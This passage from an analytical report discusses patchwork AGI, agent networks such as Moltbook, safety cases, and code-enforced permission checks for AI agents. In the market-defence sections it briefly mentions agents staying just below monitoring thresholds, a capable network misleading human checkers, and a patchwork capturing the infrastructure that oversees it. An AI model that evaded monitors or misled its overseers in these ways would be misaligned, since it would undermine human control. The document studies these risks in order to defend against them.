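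The revised version concedes that including people arguably makes the idea trivial, since a group with enough people in it can already do whatever people can do. It still counts a network as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents are in charge, setting the objectives and hiring people only for narrow tasks.

### Have single models overtaken the patchwork?

The hypothesis rests on a 2025 premise that no single model or agent came close to having all human abilities. The paper's evidence is that most models could not complete software tasks that would take a person three hours. The revised text keeps that figure, which is badly out of date. By March 2026, Cotra was reporting a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In April, according to the forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, the research group Epoch AI reported that the same model had rebuilt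 a 16,000-line biology toolkit by itself, a task Epoch believed would take an engineer weeks.

In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. The model still sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to focus on. METR judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. METR (2026) later judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, at work whose results can be checked, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six leading models met Epoch's standard for its own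 employees on tasks from Epoch's real work.

Single models still have gaps, but the gaps are smaller and seem to be similar from one model to the next. This weakens the hypothesis, because a patchwork needs agents with different gaps. Suppose a job takes ten abilities. Five agents with six abilities each could easily cover all ten between them, but five agents with nine each would still cover only nine if they all lacked the judgement to tell which findings matter.

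Falling prices also weaken the economic argument. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold each year if recent trends continue. A job that costs $10 now would cost about 4 cents in four years. A specialist at half the price would save 2 cents, which might not cover the cost of finding it. Tomašev and colleagues expect leading models to get cheaper but reply that specialists may still be slightly cheaper. A slight saving is a weak reason to build a large market. The argument is stronger for the hardest work, where the newest models may remain expensive.

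The first general system therefore looks less likely than it did in December 2025 to be a patchwork that nobody designed. It may still be a composite, since companies already sell models with scaffolds, tools and additional agents. But a company that sells such a product has designed it and can test it as a whole.

Agents will still have some reason to depend on one another as models improve. A bank's agent can see the bank's accounts and a hospital's agent can see its patients' records, and neither gains the other's access by becoming more intelligent. If a patchwork forms among very capable agents, it may be because their owners have given them different permissions and data, rather than because their skills differ.

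### Is general intelligence just a collection of skills?

A network of specialists might seem to lack something a general mind has. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argued in 2025 that intelligence means doing "more with less", as when physicists use one inverse square law to explain both gravity and electric forces. On their view, a huge collection of specialised calculators would not count as intelligent, because it would only do "more with more".

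In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) replies that human experts also mostly do "more with more", relying on a large store of specialised knowledge. Neurologists perform poorly when diagnosing heart patients. Chess experts remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but most of that advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. Kilov concludes that AGI could be an "archipelago of experts", made of millions of specialised modules with no unifying principles.

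Kilov also describes a 1980 experiment by Gick and Holyoak in which participants read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming healthy tissue. The solution has the same structure, with several weak rays meeting at the tumour from different directions. In one version, 3 of 15 participants found it without a hint. When the researchers told people to use the story, 76% found at least part of the solution in one version and everyone solved the problem in another.

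Kilov's evidence shows that expertise is narrow, but it doesn't show that a person is only a collection of expertise. A neurologist who is bad at cardiology can retrain as a cardiologist. In the tumour experiment, most participants could use the story once someone pointed it out, but few noticed its relevance by themselves. This suggests that a network of specialists would have difficulty recognising which one a new problem calls for. It would need a way to do this, and to train a new specialist if none exists. Much of its generality would then lie in the routing and training rather than in the specialists.

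For safety, what the network can do matters more than whether it counts as intelligent. A collection of calculators that could run a company or attack a power grid would be dangerous either way.

### Groups whose members are already general

Groups of agents could also matter after single agents become general. *From AGI to ASI* treats them as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which it describes informally as intelligence beyond that of large human organisations. The other routes are larger scale, new kinds of AI, and AI that improves itself.

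Genewein and colleagues draw on the philosophy of group agency, the study of when a group has beliefs and aims of its own. People often talk about companies and countries as if they had both. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) examines the same question for AI, because several simple systems might accidentally form a "super-agent" whose goals differ from those of every member.

A group's judgement can differ from its members' judgements for ordinary reasons. Suppose three purchasing agents must buy from a supplier if it is reliable and its price is fair.

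| | Is the supplier reliable? | Is the price fair? | Would this agent buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the group votes on each question and then applies the rule, it buys, even though two of its three members would not. An inspector who asked each agent whether to buy would predict the wrong decision. To get it right, the inspector has to know how the group combines its votes as well as what its members think.

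Groups of general AI agents would also have advantages over human organisations, because they could be copies of one model with the same aims and could exchange information very quickly. If every manager in a human company supervises ten people, it takes four levels to reach 10,000 staff. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AGI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so the company would need fewer levels.

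But their report also says that specialisation in current AI groups is often superficial, because the members are general models with different instructions, and that the groups tend to gain from working in parallel instead. It leaves open whether a group of similar language models can achieve more than its members could separately. This counts against the patchwork hypothesis, which depends on members having complementary skills. The report comes from the same company as the paper on that hypothesis, and Matija Franklin is an author of both. It counts less against the idea that networks will matter later, because a thousand general agents working at once could finish a large project much sooner than one, even if none of them specialised.

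### What agents have done on Moltbook

The largest open network that researchers have studied is Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents. It opened in January 2026, and Meta bought it in March. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) cites more than 1.5 million reported sign-ups by 2 February, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) gives a later figure of over two million. Far fewer agents take part. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

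It is also unclear how much of the activity is the agents' own, so a striking post could be a person's work. Several papers call the site agent-only, but *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) says both people and agents take part. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz whose title calls Moltbook a network "any human can control".

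Researchers have observed some coordination among agents. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced those norms on others. De Marzo and colleagues found that activity and popularity were distributed much as they are on human sites. In an earlier study cited by *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of upvotes. But agreeing on how to behave is different from solving problems together, and models trained on human discussions might reproduce these patterns without any shared purpose.

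Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested problem-solving directly in *Superminds Test*. They placed their own agents on Moltbook, disguised as ordinary members, and had them post 2,158 very hard exam questions. They then compared the resulting discussions with two models that often power the site's agents.

| | All 2,158 questions | The 35 questions that drew comments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 7.0% | 14.3% |
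| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 15.7% | 20.0% |
| At least one comment was right | 0.19% | 11.4% |
| The discussion as a whole was right | 0.14% | 8.6% |

The first column mostly shows that agents ignored the questions, since 98.4% of the questions drew no comments. The second column is fairer but covers only 35 questions, so the gap between the discussions and GPT-5.2 is only two answers. In both columns, discussing a question produced no more correct answers than the separate comments already contained.

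Li and colleagues also posted 103 school arithmetic problems, with the necessary facts scattered across comments by different agents. Ninety-three got no reply from other members. The other ten drew 12 attempts, 11 of them correct, so agents could combine information from several sources when they tried. In a simpler test with 50 threads, an agent only had to read the last number in a thread and post the next one. Thirty-five threads got no reply, and only 6 of the 17 replies to the others continued the count correctly.

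These results are good evidence that putting many capable agents in one place doesn't by itself create collective intelligence. They are weaker evidence about markets, because Moltbook's agents had no particular reason to answer a stranger's exam question, while agents in a market would be paid for correct work. Most of Moltbook's agents were also general assistants rather than specialists with complementary skills. It is still speculation that such a network could turn into a super-agent.

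### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose protecting people from a patchwork by having agents trade in a controlled market, with four layers of defence. The table gives one of the several mechanisms in each layer.

| Layer | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Make harmful behaviour costly or impossible | An agent pays a deposit before a high-stakes job and loses it if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence |
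| Baseline agent safety | Admit only agents that meet minimum standards | Authorised overseers can stop an agent, along with any work it has delegated to others |
| Monitoring and oversight | Detect new dangers as they arise | Overseers keep some warning thresholds secret, so that agents can't stay just below them |
| Regulation | Provide authority from outside the market | Insurers charge more for riskier agents and refuse to cover those without adequate controls |

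The deposit has to be large when the overseer misses most cheating. If an agent can gain $50 by cheating and the overseer catches one cheat in five, the deposit must exceed $250 for cheating to lose money on average. A deposit that large might also keep out honest agents with little money.

The authors expect the layers to be robust together if they mostly fail for different reasons. They acknowledge that powerful people, or the patchwork itself, could get around this by capturing the central infrastructure. If a single organisation registered the agents, held their deposits and ran the monitoring, whoever controlled it could disable several defences at once.

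Tomašev and colleagues also describe a conflict between safety and usefulness, which they call the leakage problem. Complete isolation would be safest, but a market of agents is valuable only if it can affect the outside world. Agents in a sealed market could plan an advertising campaign but never publish an advert. Any channel that lets useful work out could also let out something dangerous. They therefore prefer a partly open market in which operators define, monitor and control every channel.

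People would check important outputs before they took effect, but might not keep up. If the market produced 10,000 such outputs a day and each took two minutes to check, the job would take 42 people working eight hours a day without a break. A capable network might also learn to mislead the people checking it. One proposal is to start with narrow, easily controlled uses to find out which designs work.

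This plan seems harder to apply to the case that worries them most. A controlled market needs an operator, but a spontaneous patchwork would form among agents that no single operator governs. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, and hope buyers will pay extra for certified ones. Someone who wanted a cheap financial report could still hire uncertified agents outside the market, unless the law or the companies supplying the underlying models prevented it.

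## How can limits be checked and enforced on the whole system?

Nobody can list every agent in an open network, so proposals for such networks rely on deposits, overseers and rules of entry. An organisation that assembles its own system can list the components, see how they connect, and put its own code between them, but it still has to show that the whole system stays within its limits.

### Arguing that a system cannot do something

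Aircraft and nuclear engineers use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* reviews 112 studies and describes several kinds of claim that a safety case can include, one of which is that a system is safe because it lacks some ability. The doctor's practice, for example, might claim that its software cannot disclose a medical record to an outsider.

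A claim of this kind can rest on the system's design or on the model's supposed inability. The table classifies four such claims on this basis.

| Claim | Rests on | Evidence needed | A change that would void it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system has no network connection | Design | Inspection of the machine and its settings, and attempts to get data out | Someone adds a tool with its own connection |
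| It can run only approved tools | Design | Inspection of the code that starts tools, and attempts to start others | An update lets an approved tool do more |
| The model doesn't know a subject | Inability | Determined attempts to draw the knowledge out, including by retraining | Someone retrains the model or gives it a search tool |
| The model doesn't start tasks by itself | Inability | Long trials in realistic conditions | Someone calls the model in a loop |

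An inspector can deduce some limits from a system's design. If a machine really has no network connection, no model running on it can send a file over the internet, however capable the model is. Evidence that a model lacks an ability comes from failed attempts, which support a weaker conclusion. If 300 independent attempts all fail, testers can be about 95% confident that attempts of that kind succeed less than 1% of the time, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. They have learned little about whether a cleverer attempt would succeed, or whether the same model would succeed after more training.

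Both kinds of evidence go out of date. At most a tenth of the studies in the review connected a system's safety claims to monitoring of the system in use.

### Testing the parts and testing the whole

*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) surveys 262 papers on validating AI agents and argues that good results for each component don't establish that the system is safe, because failures often arise in the interactions between the planner, the memory, the tools and the people involved. Testing each tool separately can miss an agent that uses them in the wrong order. A medical agent might also base otherwise sensible advice on an outdated blood test from last week, even though the database, the model and the messaging program all worked correctly.

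Software testers have dealt with interacting parts for decades, according to the survey. Agents make the job harder because nobody can list every sequence of actions they might take. Their tools and models also communicate in ordinary language, whose effect can change without notice, and an agent with memory may behave differently over time.

The survey's largest group, 105 papers, dealt mainly with how well agents carry out tasks, and 97 of those used benchmarks. Only 14 papers dealt mainly with whether evidence stays valid as a system changes. None of the 47 papers on groups of agents used an assurance case, the broader term for a safety case. This count probably understates their use, because the survey classified any paper whose main product was an assurance case under regulation instead.

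Mirto and colleagues counted papers without grading them, so their figures show where researchers have worked, not how often systems fail. The earlier study of agent applications provides more direct evidence, as 83% of the confirmed vulnerabilities appeared only when several tools ran.

### Checking each action before it happens

Even a thorough test of the whole system covers only the situations testers try. Code that checks every action can also cover situations nobody tried, if someone has written the right rule.

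*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) describes a design of this kind for business software that manages clients, tasks and invoices. An employee might type "Update John's phone number", for example.

1. The code works out which actions this employee may perform, and shows the model only those. In one test, an employee with restricted rights had three of the six actions. If the code can't complete a permission check, it leaves that action out.
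2. The model proposes an action in a fixed format, with the action's name and a value for each field, such as the client and the new number.
3. If the job is sensitive or has several steps, the code displays the plan and waits for the employee to approve it.
4. The code checks the employee's permission again. It then checks that no required field is empty and that the values satisfy the rules the software applies to entries typed by people.
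5. The code looks up the client. If three clients share the name John, it lists them and asks the employee to choose.
6. The business software makes the change through its ordinary functions, which have permission checks of their own. The model never has direct access to the database.

The developers ran 25 scenarios with this design, then again with the permission filter, the validation and the approval step switched off.

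| | With the checks | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 23 | 17 |
| Harmful changes to data | 0 | 2 |
| Tasks in which a person had to step in | 8 | 0 |
| Average time for a routine action | About 6 seconds | About 4.5 seconds |

In the second version, the business software's own permission checks still stopped most of the errors. They missed two changes to the wrong client's record, because the employee had permission to change either record and the new data was in the correct form.

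The checks made each routine action about a third slower, but the system completed six more tasks than it did without them. Sohail and Haider attribute this partly to better error messages. A message that named the missing fields let the model ask for them, whereas a general failure message led it to guess. But nearly all the failures without the checks involved ambiguous names or multi-step jobs, where the full version could ask a person. So the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the code rather than from human help.

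The test was also small, with one run per scenario and one inexpensive model, GPT-4o-mini, and the developers were evaluating their own product. They describe the permission filter as a guarantee that holds whatever the model does, which is true as long as the permissions are correct. During the evaluation, an incomplete specification for one action caused five valid updates in a row to fail. That mistake was harmless, but one that granted too much permission might not be.

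### How many rules can code enforce?

Hong, She and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) looked at a wider range of rules in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. They first examined 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents. Of these, 61% gave the agent no safety rules and another 24% gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", so a programmer would have no stated rule to write a check for.

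The researchers then studied rules for assistants that handle airline bookings, car controls and medical records. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules (74%), and all but five of those needed only a simple check. Before cancelling a ticket, for example, the code can compare the customer's identity with the name on the booking. The other 33 concerned matters such as tone, invented facts, and whether a customer had "explicitly" asked for compensation.

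| Assistant and model | Tasks that broke an enforceable rule without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical, GPT-5, with a user trying to cause a violation | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

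With the checks on, agents broke none of these rules. This was guaranteed, because the code that counted violations in the first version blocked them in the second. Task completion also rose in every comparison, although the airline gains could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that completion rose because a blocked agent reads the error message and tries a safer way to do the job.

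However, restricting the tools can reduce how many tasks the system completes. When the medical assistant could write its own database requests, it completed 64% of tasks and broke a rule in 39%. Replacing that ability with eight specific tools cut violations to 23% but also cut completion to 59%. Adding the checks then raised completion to 67%.

This team also tested its own design, though mostly on tasks that other researchers had published. Language models wrote the medical rules. The researchers left out ten rules that code could have enforced, because writing them took clinical knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug. A hospital would need someone with that knowledge to write the rules and keep them current.

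### Rules that cover several actions

To prevent the leak at the doctor's practice, the code has to keep track of what the agent has already done. If it checked each action separately, both would pass, because the agent is allowed to read records and to send email. Instead, once the agent has read a record, the code could mark everything it writes from then on as private and block any of it from being sent outside. This is a form of information-flow control. It lets a designer give the agent every capability in a minimal unsafe set but prevent the agent from using them together.

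Only five of the 93 enforceable rules in the Carnegie Mellon study needed information-flow control or a rule about the order of actions. This may reflect the rules people write down more than the dangers they face, since forbidden actions are easier to think of than forbidden combinations. Sohail and Haider list a series of actions whose combined effect exceeds the user's authority as one of the dangers, but they designed none of their seven kinds of scenario to test it. Neither study therefore shows how well code prevents recombination.

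Rules of this kind would probably also block more useful work. An agent that can't send email after reading a record can't email patients their test results. The practice could allow the agent to send a record only to the patient it belongs to, at the address on file. It would then need exceptions for parents, carers and other doctors, and each exception could contain a mistake.

### When the parts come from different suppliers

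The practice might rent its model from one company and buy its records software from another. A limit in the practice's own code can keep working when the practice changes suppliers. Sohail and Haider switched from one OpenAI model to another by changing a single setting, and report that the safety checks worked as before. A claim about what the old model couldn't do would not have automatically applied to the new one.

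Suppliers can also change a component without telling the customer. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* contrasts this with aircraft software, which stays fixed after certification. If a supplier added web search to a model it hosts, the practice's claim that the model had no internet access would become false without anyone at the practice changing anything.

The organisation that connects the parts is usually the only one that knows all the connections, so it is best placed to maintain the limits. But it depends on suppliers to announce changes and to keep old versions available while it repeats its tests. A hospital group might be able to put those terms in a contract, but a small practice would probably have to accept whatever the supplier offered, unless the law made suppliers partly responsible.

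### Liability for a composite system

Aguirre's proposal of liability without fault would do that for systems high in autonomy, generality and intelligence. The liability would also be joint and several, so an injured person could claim the full amount from any responsible company, leaving the companies to divide the cost among themselves. Aguirre favours this because AI systems have long supply chains in which fault is hard to trace.

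Regulation would also become stricter as a system combined more of the three properties.

| Properties at a high level | Required before training | Required before release |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the risk and use |
| Two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, and an off switch that nobody can remove |

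These levels are hard to apply to a composite system. In Aguirre's examples, GPT-4 is strong only in generality, AlphaFold is strong in intelligence but not generality, and a trading bot is strong in autonomy. Someone might combine components like these, each subject to few requirements or none, into a system that is strong in all three. Nobody trains the assembled system, so the requirement to get approval before training may never apply. The rules on release could still apply, but they might fall on a small company that doesn't realise its product has moved up two levels.

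Some of the definitions already cover this. A system counts as strongly autonomous if people can "easily" make it perform tasks with many steps, which would include a capable model that only needs to be run in a loop. By that standard, most leading language models are now strongly autonomous even before anyone connects them to anything.

The proposed limits on computation also cover composites, because they add up the computation used to train every network that contributes to an output. Three models trained with 4 × 10^26 operations each would total 1.2 × 10^27, which exceeds the cap of 10^27. However, the count stops wherever a person has significantly changed the input, so an employee who rewrites one model's output before passing it to the next could keep the two totals separate.

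A regulator has no similar way to add one component's autonomy to another's skill, so it would have to test the assembled system. Even then, the leaking software at the doctor's practice would fall outside the strictest levels, because it is neither very general nor very intelligent. Ordinary negligence and privacy law would have to cover it.

The proposal also exempts systems from the stricter liability if they stay below a computation threshold at least ten times lower than the caps. For training, the threshold would be at most 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, so a threshold of 10^26 might exempt some of the most capable models available.

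### The pressure to remove limits

A company whose agent waits for approval may lose customers to one whose agent just finishes the job. Aguirre argues that such competition makes it very hard for any company to stop alone, because companies are competing for a share of the world economy's roughly $100 trillion in annual output. Governments face similar pressure from their rivals. This is an advocate's argument rather than a measurement, but it fits OpenAI's statement that its pause in September 2026 put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

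Suppose two companies sell similar agents, and each must decide whether to keep a limit on its agents' autonomy. The table shows one company's profit in invented units.

| | Rival keeps the limit | Rival removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps the limit | 10 | 5 |
| Company removes it | 14 | 8 |

Each company earns more by removing the limit, whatever its rival does, so both remove it and earn 8, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept it. If a law made removal cost 5 on average, a company that removed the limit would earn 9 if its rival kept the limit and 3 if its rival removed it too. Keeping the limit would earn more in both cases. The argument for binding rules is that a company could then keep a limit without losing business to a less careful rival.

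The argument depends on inspectors catching enough violations and on the law reaching every serious competitor. Aguirre accepts that a company could avoid a national ban by moving abroad, so he wants international agreements on the most dangerous systems, enforced partly through the few companies that make advanced AI chips. Controls on chips can limit computation, but they can't reveal whether a hospital has deleted the approval step from its scaffold. Enforcing that kind of limit would take audits or lawsuits. New regulation can also be slow, which is one reason Aguirre wants to clarify liability first. The EU's AI Act, for example, took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law in force.

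Companies probably face less pressure to remove some limits than others. In both 2026 studies, automatic checks were associated with more completed work, so a company would gain little by removing them. Human approval costs more, and the cost rises as agents take on longer jobs. But it is still needed in some cases, because when an employee has permission to change the records of three clients called John, code alone can't always determine which one the employee meant.
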